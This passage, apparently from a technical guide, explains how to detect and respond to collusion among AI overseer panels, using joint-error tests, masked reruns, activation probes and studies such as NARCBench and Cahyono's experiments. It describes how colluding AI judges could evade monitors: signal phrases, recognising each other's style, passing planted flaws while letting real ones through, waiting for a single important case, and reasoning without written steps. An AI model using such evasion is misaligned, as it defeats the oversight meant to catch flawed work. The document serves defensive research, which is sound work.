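| Interchangeability | Whether firms respond alike to the same costs, whoever their rivals are | Whether a verdict stays the same when the names of the author and the other overseers change | Removing a name hides an identity | Carries over (inferred) |
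| Missing near-misses | A gap between the winning bid and the losing bids | Few scores just below the approval threshold | Leaving a gap costs the participant something | Needs changing (inferred) |
| Rotation of wins | Whether firms take turns winning close auctions | Whether debaters take turns winning | Honest wins do not alternate | Carries over (inferred) |
| Dense mutual approval | Reviewers bidding on each other's papers | Overseers approving each other's work | Honest approval does not favour similar systems | Needs changing (inferred) |
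| Exclusion tests | How results change without a group's reviews | How decisions change without a group's verdicts | The pool is large and mostly honest | Does not carry over to one small panel; needs changing for a large pool (inferred) |
| Sudden change when an overseer is replaced | Breaks in prices when a cartel forms or collapses | Changes in the remaining overseers' verdicts | Nothing else changed, and the others can tell who left | Carries over (inferred) |

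Testing for interchangeability probably works better on panels than in auctions, because a panel's designer can present exactly the same case and change only the names, while an analyst of bids can only estimate each firm's costs.

A lack of near-misses is weaker evidence of collusion on a panel than in an auction. The gap loses an auction winner money, but a judge gives up nothing by leaving a gap in its scores. Honest scores may also have gaps if a model tends to give certain numbers. The designer can instead tell half the judges, chosen at random, that the approval threshold is 6 out of 10 and the other half that it is 8. Honest scores for the same change should not depend on which threshold a judge was given. If scores cluster just above whichever threshold a judge was given, the judge is aiming for a particular decision, though it may be acting alone.

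Rotation is easier to interpret in debates than in auctions, because debaters do not run out of capacity after a win. If two equally good debaters win independently of past results, the winner changes an average of 49.5 times over 100 debates, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 changes would be very hard to explain by chance. The designer has to choose at random which debater defends the right answer, because alternating sides could make honest wins alternate too. Copies of one model could avoid this test by using some feature of the case to decide who loses. The designer would then have to look for flaws that a debater names when asked alone but leaves out of the debate.

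Besides shared expertise, self-preference can explain mutual approval without collusion. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour whichever identity their instructions give them, even a false one. Overseers told that they run on the same model may therefore approve each other's work without any agreement. To test for traded favours, the designer can show a reviewer the same flawed work under two names, one belonging to a copy of its model that recently approved the reviewer's work and the other to a copy that did not. A general preference for its own model would help both copies equally, but a returned favour would help only the first.

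Exclusion tests are unreliable for small groups. In Rabinovitz and colleagues' simulations, the tests needed rings of about 20 members to work reliably. On a panel of three, removing two judges leaves the decision to the third, so any pair looks influential whenever the third disagrees with them. With a large pool and known-answer items, the designer can count how many flawed changes passed only because of a suspected group's votes. This count does not require an honest majority, but it would not distinguish a coalition from copies that share a blind spot.

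Replacing an overseer can reveal a coalition if it changes how the others behave. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, Q-learning sellers disrupted collusion because they could not interpret the language models' attempts at cooperative pricing. A new overseer might disrupt a coalition in the same way. The designer should look for changes in the remaining overseers' verdicts, since the new overseer's own skill will affect the panel's overall accuracy. Replacing the overseer on a random half of cases is also better than replacing it from a certain date, because later cases might be easier.

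### Joint errors on known-answer items

Suppose a designer plants 1,000 flawed changes and two judges, A and B, each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same flaw in about 10 cases, with a standard deviation of about 3. Instead, they both miss 40. The correlation between their errors is

(0.04 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33.

Forty joint misses are ten standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a correlation of 0.33 is ordinary for language models. Among Kohli's 36 pairs of judges, correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. The count shows that A and B do not err independently, but it does not suggest collusion.

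Some of the overlap may arise because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flaws are hard to spot, and each judge misses 55% of those but only 5% of the other 900. Each judge still misses 100 flaws in total. If the judges err independently within each group, they will both miss about 30 hard flaws and 2 easy ones. Difficulty alone would explain about 32 of the 40 joint misses.

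Kohli used a permutation test to control for difficulty. It grouped items by how much 100 people had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This keeps each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other connection between judges. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.06, far below the actual 0.39. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones models find hard, so a designer could also grade difficulty by how often overseers outside the suspected group miss each flaw.

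The known answers may be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which another automated judging system had confidently contradicted the human label. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that some labels didn't follow the written criteria, so any judge that did would seem wrong. Planting flaws that the designer can demonstrate, such as an SQL injection vulnerability with an input that triggers it, is safer.

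#### How a test can produce its own evidence

Choosing which overseers to test can also create a false alarm. A pool of 20 overseers contains 190 pairs. Even if the overseers err independently and each misses 10% of flaws, the pair with the most overlap will typically share 18 or 19 misses by luck. If the designer then tests that pair on the same items, the result will look significant. Designers can avoid this by choosing suspects using half the items and testing them on the other half.

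Murtuza (2026) made a similar mistake in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, a study of the agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict. The test shuffled the agents' names among the edits and counted pairs of edits by different agents, but its first version had already discarded every pair by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted as evidence of coordination, and the result would have looked significant whatever the agents had done.

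The corrected test gave the opposite result. In 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs of edits, the two edits came from different agents. This was significantly less than chance would predict, because agents often made several edits in a row to their own pages. Yet the agents were clearly coordinating. Murtuza found signs of messages to other agents in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. An aggregate statistic can miss coordination that is obvious to anyone who reads the edits, so a negative result from one screen is only weak evidence that a panel isn't colluding.

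### Repeating a case with the identities hidden

To find out why A and B miss the same flaws, the designer can use a masked rerun, which gives both judges the same items again in fresh sessions, with the names of authors and other judges removed. If A and B still miss 38 flaws together, their errors do not seem to depend on who is involved, which points to shared error. If they miss only 12 together, close to the 10 expected by chance, the overlap depended on who was involved, which points to coordination.

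The designer should repeat all 1,000 items, including those that one or both judges got right, because models do not always give the same verdict twice. If A and B each repeat a miss 80% of the time, independently, they will both miss only about 26 of the original 40 again (0.8 × 0.8 × 40), even if masking has no effect. When the designer repeats every item, new joint misses make up for those that disappear.

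A second rerun with the names left in shows how much the verdicts vary even when the input is unchanged. Tran and Yu (2026) measured this kind of variation in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a study of AI agents that trade and set prices, by running identical copies of a simulated market with the same random seeds. The copies' responses matched in 94% to 98% of calls when the models ran on the researchers' own server, but in only 23% to 45% when they ran through OpenAI's online service. Approve-or-reject verdicts would probably vary less than prices, but a designer who uses a commercial service cannot assume they will stay the same.

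Suppose A and B both miss 39 flaws with the names and 12 without them. If the two counts are independent, the difference of 27 has a standard deviation of about 7 (√(39 + 12)), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 39 to 30 could easily be due to chance. The second rerun also helps if judges try harder when they notice they are being tested, since they would probably try harder in both reruns.

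Each judge's own miss rate helps to explain a fall in shared misses. If A and B had both knowingly passed the same 30 or so flaws, each should now catch most of them, and its total misses should drop from 100 to about 70. If each still misses about 100 flaws, but different ones, one judge had probably been deferring to the other.

AI judges can defer to each other without colluding. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of one model answer questions, see another copy's answer and then answer again. For cases where two copies disagreed, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a model kept its own answer from the rate at which it switched to the other's. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of academic knowledge, the difference was 0.608 when labels showed whose answer was whose, and 0.024 without labels. Nobody had asked these models to collude,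 and they had nothing to gain from it. A fall from 40 joint misses to 12 therefore shows that identity affects the verdicts, but not that the judges were trying to help each other.

The designer can also find out whose identity matters by hiding the authors' names in one rerun and the other judges' names in another. If hiding the authors' names removes the overlap, A and B may independently favour the same author. If hiding the judges' names removes it, at least one judge's verdict depends on the other judge.

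Comparing named and masked reruns is close to a safe test, meaning one that honest judges pass. If the designer uses enough items, a judge that ignores names will almost surely pass, whatever its blind spots. Judges that innocently defer to a name can still fail, so a failure calls for further investigation but does not establish guilt. Counting joint errors is not a safe test, because honest judges with the same blind spot will fail it.

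### What a masked rerun misses

Removing the author's name from a text may not hide who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify a text's author without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories and articles written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other companies, its accuracy was at most 35%, and models often mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 also named the human author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. The models were told to identify the author, so these results do not show that an overseer would do so unprompted.

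If A can recognise B's style, coordination may continue after the designer removes the names. The judges would still miss 38 flaws together, and the designer would wrongly attribute this to shared error. A fall in joint misses is therefore stronger evidence of coordination than no fall is evidence against it. The designer can test the masking by asking a separate copy of A to guess who wrote the masked text. If the copy guesses well, removing the names has not hidden the author from A.

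Masking may be easier for code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) concludes that models attribute code to an author by its surface features. It cites earlier work in which variable names and comments swayed AI judges even though they didn't affect what the code did. An ordinary program can rename variables, standardise the layout and remove comments without changing what the code does. This is safer than asking a language model to rewrite the code, but judges then cannot assess the original names and comments.

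A masked rerun also misses coordination through a common convention, which works without anyone knowing who else is involved. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *More than Independent* by giving many copies of one model the same four-question quiz, with only half the answers in each copy's private notes. The copies could write on a shared wiki but open a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not say that the other players were copies.

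The copies still found each other because they tended to think of the same titles. Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer found and used one in 17% of cases with two copies and 56% with 128. But models varied greatly. In a comparison of 14, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule against sharing was in place, and copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never did even without it.

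Two judges could similarly pass any change whose description contains a particular phrase, because each expects the other to treat the phrase as a signal. They could still coordinate this way if their names were hidden, because the phrase would still be there. The designer could do another rerun with the descriptions reworded, or tell A that nobody else will vote, as the company could with its three code reviewers.

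Mixing models also makes such conventions less reliable. When Tan and colleagues combined copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, each model favoured its own titles, and the mixed groups colluded less than unmixed groups did on average. But members of a mixed panel share fewer blind spots, so an improvement after mixing does not show whether the designer has reduced collusion or shared blind spots.

Tests on two copies may give a rough idea of how a larger panel would behave. Predictions based on pairs differed from the actual collusion rate in groups of up to 16 copies by a median of 2 percentage points. Most larger groups colluded more than predicted, partly because some copies posted more answers after seeing what others had written.

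### Changing who sits together

Random assignment makes it harder for colluders to meet and also helps detect them. Because panels are random, the cases that overseer A judges with overseer B should be about as difficult as those it judges with others. If A misses more flaws when it knows B is on the panel, B's presence probably affects A's verdicts.

This test needs many cases. With panels of three drawn from 20 overseers, A and B sit together on only about 16 of 1,000 planted items, and A might miss one or two of those by honest error. With a pool of six, still in panels of three, they sit together on about 200. If A normally misses 7% of flaws, it should miss about 14 of these, so 30 misses would stand out. A designer with a large pool can put suspects together more often on planted items, which do not affect real decisions. The designer can also show A the same item twice, naming B as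 a colleague the first time and someone else the second.

Another test is whether overseers punish a colleague that stops colluding. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices, one against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that often undercut it. Each model, when paired with a copy of itself, charged about twice its costs and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then copied each market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period.

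In the pair trained against the copying rival, when one seller cut its price, the second seller ignored the cut, so the first gained. In the other pair, the second seller punished the cut by matching it in full, and the first lost money. The pairs responded differently although their prices and profits had looked almost the same. This result was fragile, as it appeared in only four of nine training runs.

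The designer could copy a panel, change one judge's approval to a rejection, and see whether the other judges treat that judge worse on later cases. This test works only if the other judges can remember or see earlier votes. It also misses coalitions that cooperate without the threat of punishment, such as copies of one model that all favor the same outcome.

### The objections of Idowu and colleagues

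Idowu and colleagues describe four obstacles to applying anti-collusion methods to AI agents. All four affect the tests above, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how serious each one is.

#### Attribution

Investigators can trace a human cartel's decision to a person, but with AI agents it is very hard to tell which weights or which part of training produced a collusive outcome, or whether an agent intended it. Idowu and colleagues worry that penalties would therefore be arbitrary.

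A designer can often act without knowing any of this, because it may be enough to know which overseers to keep off the same panel. Hiding one overseer's name at a time can show which one depends on the other. If A misses fewer flaws when it cannot see B's name, but B's verdicts don't change when it cannot see A's, then A depends on B, and B may have done nothing wrong. For larger groups, the designer can test every set of three overseers, much as Imhof and Wallimann do with firms. A pool of 20 has 1,140 such sets, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 11 honest ones. These tests do not reveal intent. To learn whether the cause is the model, its prompt or its reward, the designer would have to vary each separately.

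#### Agents that are easily copied or altered

Someone can escape an agent's record by changing the agent slightly and redeploying it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces a penalised "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%.

This is a bigger problem for an open marketplace than for a panel, where the designer chooses the overseers. The designer can record results separately for each combination of model version, prompt and tools, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changes. A company that rents its models may not notice every update, but it can regularly rerun a fixed set of items and check whether the results have shifted. Copying also helps the designer, because the comparisons above require running the same overseer many times under different conditions.

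#### Useful cooperation and collusion

Idowu and colleagues warn that strict monitoring may punish helpful cooperation while lax monitoring misses the harmful kind. They add that normal behaviour may be unknown in new applications.

Known-answer items let the designer judge coordination by its effect on errors. Suppose judges A and B both miss the same 40 flaws when they work separately. Discussion is useful if it reduces this number to 25, even though their verdicts become more alike, and harmful if it raises the number to 55, whatever the judges intended. But this test covers only the kinds of flaw that the designer thought to plant. Discussion might also help on most cases and do harm on a few important ones, so the designer should check the most serious flaws separately.

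#### Adaptation

Agents may learn what a detector looks for and avoid it. Idowu and colleagues suggest that agents might add noise to their behaviour, vary their pattern over time or find new ways to coordinate. The Japanese construction firms that received warning letters seem to have done something similar.

Joint-error tests are harder to evade, provided overseers cannot tell planted flaws from real ones, because a coalition can avoid detection only by reporting flaws. If A and B knowingly let through half as many flaws, they leave about half as much evidence but also gain about half as much. If they can recognise planted flaws, they can report those and let the real ones through. To check for this, experts can examine a random sample of ordinary cases after the panel has decided them, and the designer can compare the overseers' miss rates on real and planted flaws. This is expensive because,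 if 2% of changes contain a serious flaw, experts would have to examine about 5,000 changes to find 100 flawed ones.

Even this check would not catch a coalition that waits for a single important case. If A and B judge 9,999 cases honestly and knowingly pass a flaw in one, their joint errors will look normal.

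## Reading overseers' messages and internal activity

Two judges that plan to pass a single flawed change have to coordinate, even if all their other verdicts are honest. Their coordination may leave traces in their messages or in the models' internal activity while they write.

A conversation monitor is a language model that reads the overseers' messages, and sometimes their written reasoning, and estimates how likely they are to be colluding. Using one AI system to watch another is now typical, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The method works with any model, but it can only detect collusion that appears in what the overseers write. It can also mistake cooperation for collusion, as the text judge in *COLOSSEUM* may have done.

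The other kind of monitor looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. Most probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, and a high total counts as a warning. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out that this method requires access to the activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, but a company that rents a closed model usually does not.

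The weights are learned from labelled examples, so they depend on what the labels record. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common method for detecting deception. Researchers feed the model a factual statement as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied, and the probe learns to predict that label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes built this way did not consistently rank actual lying in the game it studied.

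### NARCBench

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues applied probes to groups of agents. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee scenarios. In one, four agents on a hospital ethics committee decide which of two patients should receive a liver. The medical criteria slightly favour Patient A, but two agents have secret instructions to push for Patient B because the hospital's largest donor wants it. Those two first agree on an approach in private. Then all four discuss the case publicly for three rounds and vote. In the control version, all four have honest instructions.

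Rose and colleagues scored each committee by combining its agents' probe scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or comparing the average of the top two with the average of the others. They could separate colluding committees from honest ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00) on each of the four models they tested.

Probes trained on the committees also worked on a blackjack game, in which one agent counts cards and uses a code hidden in ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion, including the honest ones.

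The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code on these tasks and got 17% to 23%. These figures are rough because there were at most 36 honest runs. A detector that raises no false alarms in 36 runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 8%.

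A detector with a high AUROC can still have low recall at the strict threshold a designer needs, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

NARCBench's colluders were also following instructions, but real coalitions may form without any. Oxford Engineering recounts that in July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after finding an unapproved way to communicate. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on the reviewing task that Cahyono also used, in which agents drift into accepting each other's unverified work. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

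When the agents explained their verdicts, they admitted to colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds with collusion. Their messages to each other may reveal more. On episodes from the original study of this task, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, but a classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. A conversation monitor should therefore read overseers' messages to each other as well as their explanations of their verdicts.

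### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and the same private invitation, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to collude.

They also added agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons, and committees whose chair openly favours the option the colluders want. Their committees have three to eight members, and any number of them may collude, but never all. In a second task, a board decides whether to merge a code change with a hidden flaw, and the colluders have a cover story that sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model.

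A probe built with NARCBench's recipe did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal, and it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. On a real panel, a refuser is an overseer that stayed honest when someone tried to recruit it, so these detectors would flag some of the overseers a designer most wants to keep.

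Mohsin and Rahman then retrained the probe with refusers and the other honest agents among its examples of innocent behaviour. The retrained probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61, because most of the signal had come from the instruction and the refusal sentence.

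The AUROC dropped less on code review and on two other models, where it ended between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the shortened inputs were unlike anything in the probe's training. Another comparison avoids that problem by using episodes in which the colluders kept their full instructions but neither made a deal in private nor voted for the option they were supposed to support. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on their instructions.

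A designer who can read an overseer's prompt can find instructions there without a probe. The probe is more useful for instructions that arrive by a route the designer does not check, such as a comment hidden in the code under review.

### What a monitor can find before the vote

A detector can also look better than it is if it's tested after the vote. If the test counts only successful collusion, the colluders' votes reveal them. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. The AUROC of two language models that read the conversation was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The rule would also be useless on a real panel, because the designer doesn't know which verdict a coalition wants.

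Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every detector before the vote and counted all 1,000 attempts on the committee task, including the 588 that failed. In 57% of attempts, the "silent" ones, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. To estimate how much anyone could learn from the public discussion, they had a model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of all attempts and none of the silent ones. The retrained probe caught 77% of the silent attempts, but it probably did so largely by detecting the instruction.

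Most silent attempts failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent. A public log therefore contains some sign of most successful coalitions, but the sign is weak because honest members may also argue for the wrong option. The classifier did better on code review, where it caught 36% of attempts. If the designer logs every channel, a monitor can also read the private deals, which this classifier could not read.

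An overseer's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence, but it is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their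 reasoning. An overseer's reasoning is still worth reading, but finding no plan to collude in it is weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be.

### Detecting the decision itself

To find out whether activations also reveal an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them that joining was their own choice. Under a loose definition of joining, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The researchers then trained a probe, here called the choice probe, to separate joiners from refusers.

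Because all these agents had the same prompt, the choice probe could not rely on the instruction. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93 in the main experiment, which fell to 0.73 when the instruction was removed. But at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 19% of attempts. Mohsin and Rahman raised this to 45% by adding more kinds of honest agents to its training data, while adding more examples of colluders did not help. Its worst false alarms were on agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, which is a serious drawback on a panel whose members are supposed to discuss cases.

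In a pre-registered experiment, they also tested collusion that no prompt asked for. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude deleted, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, and agents running on the second never did.

The retrained probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, although it was trained only on agents with instructions. It did almost as well (0.991) on public messages that agents wrote before any colluder had publicly argued for the wrong option. A probe can therefore respond to more than an instruction in the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman caution that this probe may have picked up some other trace of the colluders' replies in the fine-tuned model rather than a goal.

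The alarm thresholds transferred poorly. The retrained probe flagged every committee with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honestly trained copy. The choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the committees with the trained-in goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports that probes can detect sabotage and hidden goals in single models, but describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

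### Finding the members of a coalition

A designer usually doesn't know how many overseers are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman adapted a group scan, a method first used to find unusual clusters on maps. For a possible coalition C among n overseers, it computes

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|)),

where |C| is the number of overseers in C. The numerator measures how far the suspects' probe scores stand above everyone else's. The denominator allows for group size, since the average of a very small group varies more by chance. The scan picks the group with the highest S and raises an alarm if that value passes a threshold.

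Suppose five overseers have scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1. The top two average 2.8 and the rest average 0.13, so S is 2.67/0.91, or 2.9. S is only 2.0 for the top scorer alone and 2.2 for the top three, so the scan selects the top two. The best group of any given size consists of the highest scorers, so the scan needs to check only four groups instead of all 30.

In the committee task, the scan identified the exact members of the coalition before the vote. However, it used scores from the retrained probe, so it was mostly identifying which overseers had received the instruction. It also caught 76% of attempts, compared with 86% for taking the highest score. Because the scan compares overseers with each other, it cannot find a coalition that includes the whole panel.

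Panels that mix different models may be harder to monitor by reading their internal activity. In *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), a monitor of AI bidders' internal activity in simulated auctions had an AUROC of 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Mixing models still seems worthwhile because it reduces shared errors whether or not the overseers collude.

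### A checklist for testing a detector

Most of these checks come from Mohsin and Rahman's protocol, and they apply to detectors that read text or activations.

- Score the detector before the panel votes, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.
- Include overseers that receive an instruction to collude and refuse it, and overseers that coordinate honestly.
- Delete the instruction and score the same messages again.
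- Compare overseers that had the same prompt but made different choices.
- Test the detector on collusion that no prompt asked for.
- See how well trivial features do. Message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with only 0.54.
- Estimate how much any reader could learn from the messages before concluding that a probe beats text monitors.
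- Set the threshold on honest cases from the task where the detector will run. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on committees gave 2.5% on code review, and one set on code review gave 4% on committees.
- Tell the overseers that a monitor is watching. In one version of the test, this warning alone cut recall from 87% to 71%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.
- Report recall at a strict false-alarm rate, using enough honest cases to measure it. With 1,900 honest episodes, a 1% rate means 19 false alarms.

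A screen based on verdicts needs a different kind of innocent example. The test should include many pairs of judges that share a blind spot but do not coordinate, since these are the closest equivalent of a refuser.

### How many alarms would be true

If collusion is rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false, as with cartel screens. Nobody has measured how often panels collude, but suppose 50 of 10,000 do (0.5%). A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a recall of 0.86 would flag about 100 honest panels and 43 colluding ones, so 30% of its alarms would be true. With the choice probe's recall of 0.45, only 18% would be true.

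| Detector | False-alarm rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained probe | 1% | 0.86 | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| Choice probe | 1% | 0.45 | 23 | 100 | 18% |
| Retrained probe | 0.1% | 0.70 | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| Choice probe | 0.1% | 0.24 | 12 | 10 | 55% |

A stricter threshold helps a great deal. With the retrained probe, it misses eight more coalitions but avoids false alarms on about 90 honest panels. The recall figures at a 0.1% false-alarm rate are less certain, because that rate allowed only about four false alarms in Mohsin and Rahman's data. All four recall figures also come from agents instructed to collude. A detector may catch fewer coalitions that form on their own, and an even smaller share of its alarms would then be true.

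## Responding when a coalition is suspected

Collusion may be rare and many alarms may be false, so a designer's first steps should be easy to reverse. The designer pauses the decisions that the suspected overseers could have corrupted, looks for a second kind of evidence, and has a new panel decide past cases again. The designer then acts on the overseers, removes whatever led them to collude, and retests the panel.

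Idowu and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak flag would lead to closer scrutiny, a stronger one would lead to restricted communication, and sanctions would require high confidence. They also want people to be able to suspend agents immediately.

### Holding decisions and checking the alarm

The hold should cover pending decisions that depend on the suspects' votes. Urgent cases can go to a person or to a panel without the suspects.

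Before changing anything, the designer saves the messages, verdicts, prompts, model versions and full contents of each overseer's memory. The OECD advises procurement officials to keep similar records, and to make inquiries without alerting the bidders, who might destroy evidence. An overseer that keeps its own notes could overwrite them just by continuing to work. The designer can also test remedies on copies of the overseers restarted from the saved memories.

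The second piece of evidence should not be open to the same innocent explanation as the first. If a monitor flagged the overseers' messages, a second monitor may misread the same messages, so a test of the overseers' verdicts is better. The detector in the earlier example flagged 43 colluding panels and 100 honest ones. A second test that catches 80% of coalitions and wrongly flags 5% of honest panels would confirm about 34 of the true alarms and 5 of the false ones. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 30% to 87%, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

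If the second test finds shared error instead, the designer needs different models or evidence. If it finds nothing, the designer can release the decisions and keep monitoring the panel. The OECD considers a suspicious pattern over time a better indicator of bid rigging than suspicions about a single tender.

### Redeciding past cases

The designer rarely knows when a coalition formed, so the review of past verdicts should go back to the last test the suspects passed. It can start with the cases that would have gone the other way without their votes, taking the most serious first. A fresh panel that contains no copies of the suspects should judge these cases without seeing the old verdicts. It should also reconsider rejections, since a coalition can block good work.

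Some of the old decisions would be wrong even without collusion. The designer can estimate how many by giving the fresh panel a random sample of similar cases that the suspects did not judge. If the panel overturns about the same share of those decisions as of the suspects' decisions, the suspected coalition probably did little harm.

### What ended collusion in Cahyono's experiment

The right action against the overseers depends on what keeps the collusion going. Cahyono tested this with pairs of agents that had come to accept each other's unverified work. The agents ran on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and each kept its full history from earlier episodes. Cahyono counted collusion as formed once both agents had accepted each other's unverified work in two episodes, and saved the pair's history at that point.

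This produced 15 histories per model. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, usually for four or five more episodes, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
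| Reward stops and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

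The pairs needed the reward to start colluding, but not to continue. Pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement were no more willing to give it up when the reward stopped.

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but it may have been too small. An agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict and another 10 when its partner judged its work correctly. If both had done their tasks correctly, accepting each other's work earned each agent 20 points, or 10 after the penalty, while rejecting it earned nothing. Agents therefore still gained by colluding, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger penalties. Naming the violation reduced collusion in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, but in only six of DeepSeek's and three of Gemini's.

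#### Replacing an overseer

Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer by wiping its memory. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so joint acceptance ended. But the other agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. On a panel that needs two approvals, the remaining agent would still supply one.

While the reward remained in place, newcomers also learned to accept. When the newcomer ran on a different model, the pair accepted together at least twice within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 for two fresh agents with the same mix of models. So the game's rewards explain much of why collusion returned, and the remaining colluder made it more likely. The newcomer's model also mattered. Collusion returned in 27 of 30 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, but in only 13 of 30 when the pair combined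 GPT-6-Luna and Gemini.

Replacing group members has worked better with people. Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, had groups of three students set prices between 90 and 102 for goods that cost 90 to supply. For ten rounds they could agree on a price, and afterwards they could not. In groups that stayed together, the market price averaged 6.0 above cost while agreements were possible and 5.7 afterwards. When the experimenters moved everyone into groups of strangers, the margin fell from 4.5 to 2.6, close to the 2.1 in groups that had never been able to agree.

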